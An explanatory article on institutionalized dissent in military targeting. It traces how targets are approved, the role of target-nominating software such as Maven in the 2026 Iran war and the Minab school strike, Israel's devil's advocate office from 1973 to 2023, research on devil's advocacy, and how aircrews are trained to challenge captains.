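# Institutionalized dissent and devil's advocacy in military targeting decisions

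## How a target is approved and where someone can object

Institutionalized dissent is a standing arrangement that makes it someone's task, right or duty to object to a decision before an organization acts on it. Aviation, surgery and other dangerous trades have such arrangements, and armed forces have set up several for decisions about what to attack. An intelligence service may employ a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view whatever they believe. A coalition member may keep the right to withhold its aircraft from a given strike. These arrangements are needed because, in the experience of Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged" (quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

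A target nomination is a proposal, by a person or by software, to attack a particular person, object or place. The targeting cell is the staff who develop nominations, check them and submit them for a commander's approval. It is called a strike cell when it runs attacks in real time. Deliberate targeting, in which staff plan attacks in advance, could take "days to weeks", according to Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded the air campaign against Islamic State. Dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear during operations, takes minutes, according to Butler, Dee and colleagues in *Dynamic Command, De-Centralized Execution*.

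### A planned target, from nomination to weapon release

Suppose an analyst believes a walled compound at the edge of a coastal town is a naval headquarters. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's joint targeting doctrine (2018), nominating the compound as a target creates an electronic folder, where staff gather intelligence on it and planning and legal notes. Most people who later handle the target know it only through that folder.

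Next, analysts and targeteers (the specialists who connect targets to the commander's objectives) identify what the compound does, exactly where it is and why it matters. They can draw on imagery, intercepted signals and older reports, and they may have weeks. The joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, can ask the intelligence agencies to vet the target if the risk of mischaracterizing it is high or if civilians may also use it. Vetting is optional, and the doctrine advises against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies. If asked, an agency analyst can object, for example by saying that the navy moved out years ago, but a doubtful reply doesn't remove the commander's authority to strike.

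A validation board then checks the compound against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that govern when forces may shoot. Military lawyers advise on the law, but the commander normally makes the decision. A no-strike list also covers schools, hospitals, embassies, religious sites and other protected places, but only those that someone has entered on it.

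Certified staff estimate civilian harm by pairing the compound with a weapon and calculating the likely damage to the people and buildings around it. The commander uses the estimate to judge proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Under the doctrine, a casualty figure alone is never enough to decide the question, and targets above a set threshold go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The estimators generally take the compound's identification from the folder, so if it is really a school, their calculation will not reveal the error.

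The compound reaches the commander as an entry on a prioritized list, with a summary briefing. The commander can approve, reject or change the list. The doctrine recommends giving the intelligence agencies another chance to raise concerns before the decision to engage, especially when much time has passed since validation. There is usually still time at this stage to send a question back to an analyst, because planning and coordinating aircraft sorties requires 72 hours of lead time (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026).

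The people who release the weapon are the last in the process. They receive a tasking order, plan their own mission with access to the target material, and are supposed to confirm that the target is at the location given in the order and still worth attacking. An aircrew may watch the target through a sensor for a few minutes, but sailors who launch a cruise missile at a set of coordinates do not see it.

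### The same decision in minutes

In dynamic targeting, the doctrine compresses this into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Say a drone crew notices a truck leaving the compound. At the find step, the crew and the analysts watching its video decide whether the truck might be a target. If they can't tell, they keep looking. At the fix step, they turn more sensors on the truck, identify it, and estimate how long it will remain open to attack. At the track step, they keep it in view, and if they lose it, they have to repeat the fix step.

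The target step includes most of the work that a deliberate process spreads over days. The strike cell checks that attacking the truck would comply with the law and the rules of engagement, estimates civilian harm, picks a weapon and gets approval. Because this step has so many requirements, the doctrine lets staff start on them during the earlier steps. After the engagement order goes out, the crew keeps checking the truck's identification until weapon release. Assessment follows the strike, so an objection raised then is too late to save anyone in the truck.

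Who approves a strike depends on the campaign. Butler and colleagues write that in the campaign against Islamic State, the air operations center kept the final say over dynamic strikes because pilots could reach it by radio. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete most of the targeting steps by itself, with a much shorter approval process. The doctrine also allows for staff knowing less about a dynamic target than about a planned one.

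The time for review depends on how long the target can still be hit, so an objector who asks for another look is asking colleagues to risk losing it. Early in the process, an object that nobody can classify stays under observation, but after approval the attack goes ahead unless someone objects.

### Forms of dissent, ranked by force

Authentic dissenters believe the objections they raise, while a devil's advocate may not. Objectors also differ in how far one objection can, by itself, prevent a weapon's release. The table lists them by their effect on a single attack, strongest first.

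| Form | What the objector does | What happens to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stop authority | Halts the action at once, without first persuading a superior | It stops until someone with authority restarts it |
| Veto | Withholds consent or means; a coalition member's red card keeps its own forces, bases or airspace out of an attack | It loses that contribution, though others may go ahead |
| Refusal | Declines to take part | It waits for a replacement, if it waits at all |
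| Formal advice | Gives an expert opinion through an official role | The commander weighs the advice and may overrule it |
| Challenge | Tells the person in charge that something appears wrong | It continues unless that person acts on the challenge |
| Assigned devil's advocacy | Argues the opposite case because that is the job | It may change if the argument persuades, often well before anyone picks a target |
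| Complaint after the event | Reports the attack to a superior, an inspector or the public | Nothing, though the next attack may go differently |

Ranking these forms of objection by other measures would change their order. A complaint that leads to new rules may protect more people than a refusal that ends one pilot's career, and a squadron that refuses together can achieve what no single pilot can. A protected channel is a route for raising these objections, not another form of objection. It guarantees an answer, keeps a record and forbids reprisal.

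### Between obedience and refusal

Soldiers must obey lawful orders and refuse clearly unlawful ones, of which the textbook example is an order to shoot prisoners. The US Manual for Courts-Martial allows courts to infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys risks being wrong. The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a soldier who carries out a manifestly unlawful order cannot plead the order as a defense.

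Doubts about a target are usually about facts. An order to strike an enemy headquarters is lawful on its face, but an analyst may suspect that the headquarters is the building next door, that the imagery is three years old, or that a small figure on the roof is a child. The attack may kill civilians for nothing if the analyst is right, but an analyst who refuses and is wrong has disobeyed a lawful order and may have let an enemy commander escape. Even confirming that a child is nearby would not by itself make the strike unlawful, because proportionality permits some expected civilian harm.

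The law places the burden of resolving doubt mainly on those who plan and decide on attacks. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but never ratified, obliges them to do everything feasible to verify a target. It also requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Neither duty helps much if the person with the doubt never speaks to the person with the authority. For most doubters, the useful forms of dissent are therefore those short of refusal, which a commander can overrule or not hear.

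### Software that nominates targets

A machine nomination is a target nomination that software generates or ranks. The software is a type of decision-support system, which finds patterns, predicts or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates them. The paper uses the word "support" with some caution because such systems can also diminish the human role.

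The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the process. Maven combines intelligence feeds on one map; US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite or drone video with a yellow box, and analysts validate the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same program. Maven later incorporated Anthropic's language model, Claude. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), commanders could use it to generate lists of targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and get new lists within minutes of a damage report.

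The figure most often given for Maven's pace is that 20 people did work that had taken about 2,000 in 2003. It comes from exercises in which the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the Iraq invasion. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date this result to 2022, while CSIS dates it to an exercise series in 2023 and 2024. The comparison measures staff and output, not errors. It also implies that far fewer people handle each target, so fewer could notice a wrong building.

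Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. A small cell that no longer has to hunt for data could examine each target more closely than a large one did. Whether it does depends on what commanders want done with the time saved. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to produce as many targets as possible.

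The 2026 war with Iran fits Feldstein's description better. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. The White House counted more than 13,000 in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day, and Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer for each target because staff can prepare a first day's targets long in advance. Feldstein calls the review window "exceedingly small" but gives no number. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Critics accept that a person approves each strike but worry that approval becomes a formality through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount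 evidence against it.

One of the first day's strikes hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor counts 156 dead, including 120 children; Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The school had once been part of a military base, and Klare reports a preliminary US assessment that intelligence maps had never been updated to show the change. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a likelier cause than new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who worked from the old information had little reason to doubt the target.

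In July the Turkish news agency Anadolu relayed a CNN report, based on three sources, that senior commanders had disregarded database warnings about the age of the intelligence. The Decoder reported that the military had missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. As of late November the Pentagon had not released its findings, so these accounts rest largely on unnamed officials. If they are accurate, the doubt was on record before the strike, but in a form that did not stop it.

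### Five questions for every case

Cases as different as a warship's control room and a coalition headquarters can be compared by asking the same questions of each. The first is who could object, which depends on what each person could see as well as on rank. At Minab, that includes whoever wrote the note. The second is who had to answer an objection. The published accounts of Minab name nobody with a duty to reply to a database warning. The third is what happened if nobody answered, and at Minab the target stayed on the list. The fourth is how much time there was. The Minab records had been out of date for years, but how long the last reviewer had is unknown.

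The fifth is the consequence of objecting. A refusal can lead to a court-martial, while a challenge may only annoy a superior or give the target time to drive away during a second check. Even that can be enough to keep a junior analyst in a busy strike cell quiet.

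## Israel's devil's advocate office since 1973

An army can make objecting less personally risky by making it somebody's job. Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, has kept a small office for this purpose for about fifty years. The office tests Aman's beliefs about Israel's enemies, and its papers can reach the country's leaders. In September 2023 the office's head warned those leaders, by his own account four times, that Hamas would soon start a confrontation.

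### The failure of 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, October 6, 1973. Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, had seen both armies massing, but its analysts were committed to a theory Israelis now call "the conception". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike Israeli air bases, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Aman therefore explained the Egyptian build-up as a large exercise almost until the attack. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

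A few people had read the evidence correctly. Zvi Zamir, who headed the foreign intelligence service Mossad, warned the government that Egypt and Syria intended to attack. Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov of the army's Southern Command wrote on October 1 and 3 that Egypt's military exercise could be cover for an assault across the Suez Canal. His superior did not pass the reports on.

After the war, a commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, concluded that Aman's dominance over intelligence assessment was a main cause of the failure. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, lists the structural remedies it proposed: an intelligence adviser to the prime minister from outside the military, a larger research unit in the Foreign Ministry, a new analysis unit in Mossad, and the restriction of Aman to military questions. Each would have given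 the government a second opinion from outside the army, but they mostly did not last. Zamir blamed Aman, which refused to give up its position, and ministers who did not want the prime minister to gain so much authority over intelligence.

Roll's list does not include the devil's advocate office, but *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) credits the commission with recommending it. The fullest history is *The Devil's Advocate* (Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, 2023), written with access to Aman's internal documents. It describes the office as a product of the war and of the commission's conclusions, along with the "different opinion" document, in which a dissenting analyst can set out a view. Aman may have found the office easier to accept than the other reforms because Aman remained the country's main assessor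 and employed its own critic.

### What the office does

The office's Hebrew name means roughly "review department", though translators also use "control" or "supervision". Its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is a Talmudic phrase for an argument that the opposite is more likely. Colonels have headed the office. Tamir Hayman, a recent chief of Aman, made it a civilian body, and by the time of the 2023 attack it had shrunk to one civilian employee and a few reservists, according to Hanauer and Connell.

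Although the office is small, its papers go to the director of military intelligence and to all the major decision-makers, according to *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) by Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of Aman's research division. The research division, whose work the office criticizes, therefore can't keep a paper from them. But none of these descriptions includes a requirement that recipients reply.

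The office mostly writes comments and notes on the research division's assessments. Its strongest instrument, which it uses rarely, is a formal Ipcha Mistabra paper. The paper presents information, assessments and arguments like any other research document, but it defends the opposite of the prevailing view, whether or not the head of the office believes it. The paper can be useful even if it is wrong, because if Aman's leaders find the opposite case reasonable, they have reason to distrust their own assessment and should examine it again.

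*Intelligence Supervision*, a review of the Sternberg book from the Israeli research institute INSS, describes two difficulties in the office's work. Research papers often state their claims so loosely, or mix so many together, that a critic has little to attack. And a critic who sets out to shock colleagues damages relations with them, and may lose access to the discussions where assessments take shape. The book therefore recommends an approach between confrontation and conversation. It also finds that the office was most effective when the chief of Aman trusted its head, so the office's independence depends in practice on the officer whose organization it criticizes.

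The "tenth man rule", a popular account of Israeli practice, appears to be fiction, although Israel did institutionalize contrary argument. In the film *World War Z* (2013), a Mossad agent explains that when nine advisers dismiss a danger, the tenth has to argue that it is real, however far-fetched it seems. Sternberg and colleagues open their book with this scene, which they treat as popular culture. They go on to describe the Israeli practice as a standing department that chooses which assessments to contest and doesn't need a nine-to-one vote to act.

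### Lebanon and the missile

Three former heads of the office, Even, Kashi and Israel, describe their own cases in *Review Through Four Stories*, a chapter of the same book. They acknowledge that their account is one-sided, which matters because the stories mostly show that they were right.

The first case concerns southern Lebanon, where Israel held a strip of territory and was losing soldiers to the militia Hezbollah. In the late 1990s, Aman assessed that a withdrawal without Syrian consent would bring more attacks, this time on Israel itself. On March 27, 1998, the office issued a formal Ipcha Mistabra paper by its head, Colonel Shmuel Even, which predicted that attacks would fall significantly, at least for the next few years. He had no secret source and based the prediction on the parties' interests. Hezbollah, Syria and Lebanon had wanted an Israeli withdrawal for years, he reasoned,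 and large attacks across the border would risk bringing the army back.

Aman's leaders discussed the paper at several meetings and rejected it. The office issued a second one in May 1999. Colonel Shlomo Kashi, who became head that November, repeated the argument in two more papers in early 2000, and his opponents in meetings used the lack of supporting intelligence against him. A further paper in mid-May drew no recorded response. Israel withdrew later that month. Attacks along most of the border did fall in the following years, but Hezbollah kidnapped soldiers in October 2000 and again in July 2006, and the second kidnapping led to war.

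A former head of the research division, Yossi Baidatz, has called this the office's great and only success. The office's papers were more accurate than persuasive. Prime Minister Ehud Barak's office read them, and they helped him in discussions with the generals, but he had already decided to leave Lebanon by July 2000. Aman barely changed its position. The withdrawal was one of the most disputed questions in Israeli policy, and analysts in the research division were allowed to dissent in writing. Even and colleagues also note that none of them published a "personal opinion" on the question before the withdrawal, apart from Kashi in his previous posts.

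The second case is closer to a targeting decision, because it concerned a specific weapon and the safety of particular ships. In April 2003 Kashi was teaching a course for naval intelligence, and his students asked whether Hezbollah could threaten the Israeli navy. The standard answer was that it had no suitable weapon. Kashi asked them whether Iran made shore-to-ship missiles, whether it would refuse them to Hezbollah, and whether Hezbollah would turn them down. The answers suggested that Hezbollah probably had the missiles and that Israel had either failed to collect the evidence or failed to understand it. Kashi then searched the databases and found several reports, some of which pointed to the C-802, a Chinese-designed missile.

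He wrote to naval intelligence the next day, with copies to Aman's research offices. Nobody answered. Kashi put the matter in a file of unsolved questions and checked it every month for three years, but did not write to naval intelligence about it again. On July 14, 2006, two days into the war, a Hezbollah missile hit the Israeli warship *Hanit* off Beirut and killed four of its crew. That morning the head of naval intelligence had asked his staff whether Hezbollah had anything that could hit a ship. Most said no, while one lieutenant colonel disagreed but had only a gut feeling to go on.

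When Kashi reminded his superiors of his letter, a search turned up a reply that naval intelligence had drafted in July 2003 but never sent. The draft acknowledged the reports but argued that Iran would have no reason to give such a sophisticated weapon to a terrorist organization. That argument was weak because Iran had already supplied Hezbollah with long-range rockets, and Kashi could have challenged it if he had received the reply. The navy's inquiry listed a lack of warning intelligence among the causes until Kashi got himself into the meeting and described the letter. The office had the access to raise the doubt and the evidence to support it, but nobody had to respond, and the navy didn't change its assessment.

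### Four warnings in September 2023

On October 7, 2023, Hamas fighters broke through the Gaza border, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. The head of the devil's advocate office had disputed Israeli leaders' assumption that Hamas was deterred and preferred to govern Gaza in peace. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a report by Israel's Channel 12, he wrote to military and government decision-makers on September 21 and 26. He also made his case in a speech to Aman's yearly assessment meeting on September 26 and to the chief of military intelligence at that week's regular debate on September 27.

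His central claim was that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, mainly because it stood to lose from two developments. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery.

The dates given for the four warnings fall within a single week, between sixteen and ten days before the attack, although press reports describe them as spanning three weeks. The account comes from a letter the officer wrote on December 3, after the attack, and the published reports quote neither of the September notes in full, but the letter gives dates and audiences that others could check. According to Channel 12's headline, he imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", much less than an invasion by thousands of men. Even a minister who fully believed the warnings would have learned only that trouble was likely, not where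 to send troops.

Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass invasion, which it called Jericho Wall. A sergeant known publicly as V, who served in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, saw that Hamas units were rehearsing the plan. V wrote in an e-mail to the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and other senior intelligence officers that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel had answered V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me", and an officer in the unit argued that analysts had to separate what Hamas staged for show from what was realistic.

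The devil's advocate's general argument about motives and V's detailed evidence about capability would have supported each other. The devil's advocate could reach top decision-makers, while V's warning stopped with middle-ranking officers. The officer's letter, as quoted, does not mention Jericho Wall or the drills. An office of one civilian and a few reservists, responsible for every front from Gaza to Iran, could hardly have read the traffic in which V found them.

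V received a dismissive answer, but the published accounts record no reply to the office's notes. Objecting was also riskier for some people than for others. It was part of the job for the head of the office, but Hanauer and Connell report that a commander threatened to court-martial one of the young women who watched the border cameras if she kept talking about "nonsense".

They doubt that a larger office would have made much difference, because the leaders it addressed were unwilling to believe it. That is plausible, but the office's size could still have mattered. A skeptical general can dismiss an argument about Saudi diplomacy more easily than a list of six battalions and their weekly drills, and compiling such a list takes staff. In the early hours of October 7, at most three hours before the attack, the chief of the general staff, Herzi Halevi, told Aman to reexamine its information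 and question the assumption that Hamas did not want war. It was the first known request of that kind from a senior leader about Gaza.

### The inquiries after the attack

The army published parts of its internal review in February 2025. According to Roll, it found that Aman's assumptions about Hamas had kept officers from interpreting the signs correctly, and that they had not used contrary evidence to challenge those assumptions. The office existed to make such challenges, but Roll's account of the review does not mention it. A committee under the retired general Sami Turgeman then examined 25 of the army's investigations (Israel National News). Its main findings, released in November 2025, listed six primary causes, with failures of intelligence and of concept first (Lappin, 2025, *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*).

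Israeli intelligence scholar Uri Bar-Joseph argues in *Between Two Failures* that Aman's mechanisms for review and doubt failed in 2023 as they had in 1973. In *The Perfect Storm*, Kuperwasser calls on Israel to rethink how it forms assessments, trains analysts and reviews their work, and he especially emphasizes organizational culture. Neither man suggests that Aman could fix the problem by adding staff to the devil's advocate office.

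The reforms that have gone furthest have other aims. Israel National News describes a program that doubles the number of intelligence officers in battalions, creates forward intelligence units and sharply cuts the time between detecting a target and attacking it. More intelligence officers near the front might help someone like V be heard, but the shorter interval leaves less time to question a target.

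### Does an assigned advocate work?

Even and colleagues would rather judge the office by its influence on how senior officers and analysts think than by how often it was right. If its assessments were reliably better than the research division's, they point out, Aman should close the division and keep the office. INSS quotes a similar standard from the end of the book: the office succeeds if it makes analysts compete over the interpretation of evidence. This approach has some merit, but the standard is so loose that it is hard to say what would count as failure. Laboratory experiments are artificial, but they at least compare groups with and without an advocate.

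Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, had small groups of business students recommend a strategy for a company. In groups using devil's advocacy, half the members wrote a recommendation and listed its assumptions, the other half criticized both, and the first half revised them until everyone could accept the result. In groups using dialectical inquiry, the second half had to build a rival plan on contrary assumptions. The remaining groups talked until they agreed. Both structured methods produced better recommendations and better assumptions than free discussion, and dialectical inquiry was best at revealing assumptions. The free-discussion groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to work together again, which may help explain why organizations do not adopt the other two methods more readily.

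In a meta-analysis of laboratory studies, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, Schwenk (1990) found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the "expert" approach, in which people receive a recommendation with no organized criticism of it. This comparison is the most relevant to a commander, who usually receives a finished recommendation from staff.

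These experiments compare an assigned critic with no critic. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared an assigned critic with a person who actually disagreed. They tested three kinds of advocate. The group did not know the first advocate's real view, knew that the second agreed with the assigned position, and knew that the third did not. The authentic dissenter stimulated better and more original thinking than any of the three. Assigning the role weakened the effect even when the advocate believed the argument and the group knew it. In a related experiment published the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found signs that a devil's advocate led people to think up further support for the view they already held.

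*Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) tested confirmation bias in 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three. In some groups all three favored the same option beforehand, and in others one person disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The groups then chose more articles to read. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to keep them from choosing mainly articles that supported their preference, partly because it made them less confident.

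The student exercise involved no generals, and its outcome was a mark on a written plan. Rank could make the results worse for authentic dissenters, who in these studies faced equals and risked nothing. V sincerely disagreed with a lieutenant colonel and did not prevail. Nemeth's findings do, however, fit a problem with the Israeli office. Its head says he believed the warning of September 2023, but recipients knew that his job was to produce contrary arguments, so they could treat a real alarm as another exercise. Even and colleagues remark that people also get used to warnings. In 2000 Aman's chief dealt with the ambiguity by asking Captain Liat Levy of the research division what she herself thought. She had written an internal Ipcha Mistabra paper predicting that Hezbollah would not resort to terrorism after a withdrawal. She answered that there would be a little, but not "peace and quiet".

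Language models have recently taken the role as well. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which groups received recommendations from a prediction model, and an advocate run by a language model argued against either the recommendation or the group's majority. The advocate either took part in the conversation or only posted its objections. The researchers found evidence that an advocate arguing against the recommendations could help groups rely on them more appropriately, accepting good advice and rejecting bad. Participants usually felt little extra workload and rated the conversational versions more highly. Language models have improved greatly since, so a new version would argue better. Nemeth's results still give some reason to doubt that officers would take its objections more seriously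 than a colleague's, since everyone knows the machine argues on instruction.

The best argument for an appointed devil's advocate is that sincere dissent is often unavailable. Nobody can order an analyst to disagree sincerely, and before the Lebanon withdrawal almost nobody in the research division did so in writing. Sternberg and colleagues hold that people defend their egos and cannot be relied on to find their own blind spots, so a culture of review requires an institution for it. They cite the Catholic Church, where the term originated. Its devil's advocate argued against candidates for sainthood for almost four hundred years, until a reform in 1983 largely ended the role and the number of new saints rose sharply. The same reform also simplified the rest of the procedure, which weakens the example. The office does cost very little, and avoiding one war would pay for it many times over.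 Even a paper that Aman rejects may give a prime minister a reason to question the generals.

### Why the office seldom reaches a single target

None of these accounts describes the office reviewing a target nomination. INSS reports that some commanders wanted it to look beyond intelligence at the army's own plans, but its work narrowed again to Aman's research products, working methods and structure. Only one of the book's cases ended in an air strike, Israel's 2007 bombing of a nuclear reactor in Syria. The dispute there was over whether the reactor existed, and the dissenters who pressed the question were analysts in the nuclear research branch. The book describes the office's own contribution as limited.

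Part of the reason is that the office tests claims such as "Hamas is deterred", which an outsider can attack with logic and public facts, as Even did on Lebanon. Those tools are much less useful against a claim that a certain building is a headquarters. Disproving it may require recent imagery, or someone who knows that the tenants moved out. The office's papers also took days to write, and the debate on Lebanon lasted more than two years, while a strike cell may decide in minutes whether to hit a moving vehicle.

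Even with days to review planned targets, there would be too few reviewers. Suppose an office has five people and each careful review takes one person four hours. The office can complete ten reviews in an eight-hour day. If the targeting cell nominates 100 targets that day, 90 go forward without a review. Reviewing all 100 would require 50 people, or the five could spend 24 minutes on each, which is enough time to read the target folder but probably not to find its errors. At about 340 strikes a day, the average in the 2026 war with Iran, ten reviews would cover three percent.

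Software that nominates targets widens this gap because it speeds up the proposals but not the criticism. INSS quotes the Sternberg book on the same problem in ordinary intelligence work, where the flood of data increases the disparity in size between the office and the organization it reviews, and analysts increasingly trust automation. A language model could supply criticism fast enough, but if it read only the target folder, it could not detect that a former barracks had become a school unless the folder contained some sign of the change. It would need separate access to recent images and local records, and a person would still have to act on what it found.

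A small office could do more for targeting by challenging an assumption that many targets share than by reviewing targets individually. It might argue, for instance, that records of a building's use shouldn't be trusted after two years, and then check a random sample of nominated targets against recent imagery. One such paper, written months before a war, could affect thousands of targets. It might catch errors like the outdated record of the school at Minab. The Israeli office already practices this kind of devil's advocacy, but it challenges assumptions about an enemy's intentions rather than a database.

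Such an office would not help with an error that first appears on a screen during an attack. To help then, a challenger must already be in the operations room and know the case as well as the person in charge does, much as a copilot knows the flight.

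## How aircrews are trained to challenge the captain

Part of a copilot's job is to notice the captain's mistakes and point them out in time. Airlines began teaching this skill only in 1981, through crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to share information and junior members to challenge the captain. Several accidents in the 1970s prompted the change. In two of them, a junior crew member voiced a correct doubt, but too weakly to change the captain's mind.

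### What the junior crew said at Tenerife and Portland

On March 27, 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 and a Pan American 747 were on the same runway in fog at Tenerife, in Spain's Canary Islands. As the KLM captain prepared to take off, his copilot told him, "Wait a minute, we don't have an ATC clearance", meaning permission from air traffic control. The captain said he knew that and told him to ask for it. The controller gave them the route to fly after takeoff, but not permission to take off. While the copilot was still reading the route back, the captain opened the throttles. This time the copilot didn't object. He told the controller they were "now at takeoff", which the controller took to mean that the plane was in position and waiting.

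The flight engineer, who monitored the aircraft's systems, then heard the Pan American crew promise to report when they had left the runway. "Is he not clear, then?" he asked. The captain hadn't caught the question, so the engineer repeated it, and the captain answered with an emphatic "Oh, yes". The planes collided about 13 seconds later, according to the transcript in the US Federal Aviation Administration's accident summary, *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*. The crash killed 583 people. Spanish investigators thought the captain's great prestige may have kept the other two from objecting further. *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), the official report by Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, lists the captain's answer to the engineer as one of four parts of the fundamental cause.

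On December 28, 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 heard a loud thump as they lowered the landing gear near Portland, Oregon. The captain circled for about an hour while the crew checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared the passengers. The plane had about 13,300 pounds of fuel when it began to circle and burned about 220 pounds a minute, but nobody in the cockpit said that the fuel would last only about an hour.

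The copilot asked more than once how much fuel they had. At 17:50, with about 5,000 pounds left, the captain planned on another fifteen minutes, and the flight engineer told him that this would "really run us low on fuel here". Later the engineer reported "about three on the fuel and that's it", meaning 3,000 pounds. The captain replied with instructions in case the gear collapsed on landing. The plane was about five nautical miles from the airport and flying away from it. When the copilot warned that they were losing an engine, the captain asked, "Why?" By the time they asked to begin their approach, one engine had stopped and they were about 19 miles from the airport. Ten of the 189 people aboard died, including the flight engineer.

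The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) concluded that the copilot had made only "subtle comments" about fuel until the first engine failed. Investigators could not say whether he and the engineer had failed to grasp the danger or failed to get it across to the captain. The difference matters because assertiveness training can't help someone who hasn't noticed the problem. United's operations manual already required crew members to tell the captain immediately if they saw a departure from safe practice, but the captain had 27,638 flying hours, more than five times the copilot's total.

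### From the accident reports to a course

The National Transportation Safety Board asked for captains to be trained in "participative management" and the rest of the cockpit crew in assertiveness. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United started the first airline program two years later. Other airlines soon followed, and regulators eventually made the training compulsory, according to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*.

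The earliest courses focused on the captains most likely to resist information from their crews. Silverman, Spiker and colleagues (1997), in *A Combat Mission Team Performance Model*, write that much of the material was too "touchy-feely" for aircrews to accept as necessary for flying. Later courses trained the whole crew and taught specific behaviors that instructors could watch for and correct.

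The US Air Force now requires crew resource management training for aircrew. Its *Cockpit/Crew Resource Management and Threat & Error Management Program* (2021) includes civilian safety among its goals. The syllabus covers assertiveness, persistence and "legitimate avenues/methods of dissent", and lists rank, age, experience and position as barriers to communication.

### Four steps and a rule

Crews commonly learn to raise doubts through graded assertiveness, which means starting politely and becoming more forceful if the captain does not respond. One version, which the airline captain and psychologist Robert Besco developed in the 1990s, has four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency. A probe is a question that might lead the captain to discover the mistake. An alert states what is wrong. At the challenge step, the junior crew member says that the current course of action is unsafe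 and names a better one. The emergency step is a warning of immediate danger, followed by action if necessary.

Suppose a captain, landing at night, lines up with a taxiway that runs beside the runway. In a strike cell, the equivalent mistake would be a drone crew's camera centered on the building next to the approved target. The same four steps might go like this:

| Step | Copilot to captain | Analyst to strike cell |
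|---|---|---|
| Probe | "Which lights are you lining up on?" | "Can you confirm which building is the target?" |
| Alert | "Those are taxiway lights. The runway is to our right." | "The approved building has a courtyard. This one doesn't." |
| Challenge | "We're lined up with the taxiway. We need to go around." | "This is the wrong building. We need to hold fire and check the coordinates." |
| Emergency | "Go around now!" The copilot takes the controls if the captain doesn't climb. | "Stop the strike, wrong building!" The analyst then depends on someone else to stop it. |

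At Portland, the copilot's questions about fuel were probes, and the engineer's remark about running low was an alert. Neither man reached the challenge step in time. With 5,000 pounds of fuel left and the engines burning 220 pounds a minute, either could have said, "We have about 22 minutes of fuel, and we need to turn toward the airport now."

A jet three nautical miles from the runway at 140 knots will reach it in about 77 seconds, which is enough time for all four steps if the copilot is quick. At Tenerife, only about 15 seconds passed between the engineer's first question and the collision. A crew member with that little time has to start with the emergency step.

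The two-challenge rule covers a captain who doesn't respond at all. In the version US Army aviators learn, if the pilot at the controls fails to answer two challenges in a row, the other pilot takes over. A junior pilot doesn't need permission to do this and doesn't have to work out whether the senior pilot is ill, confused or staring at a warning light.

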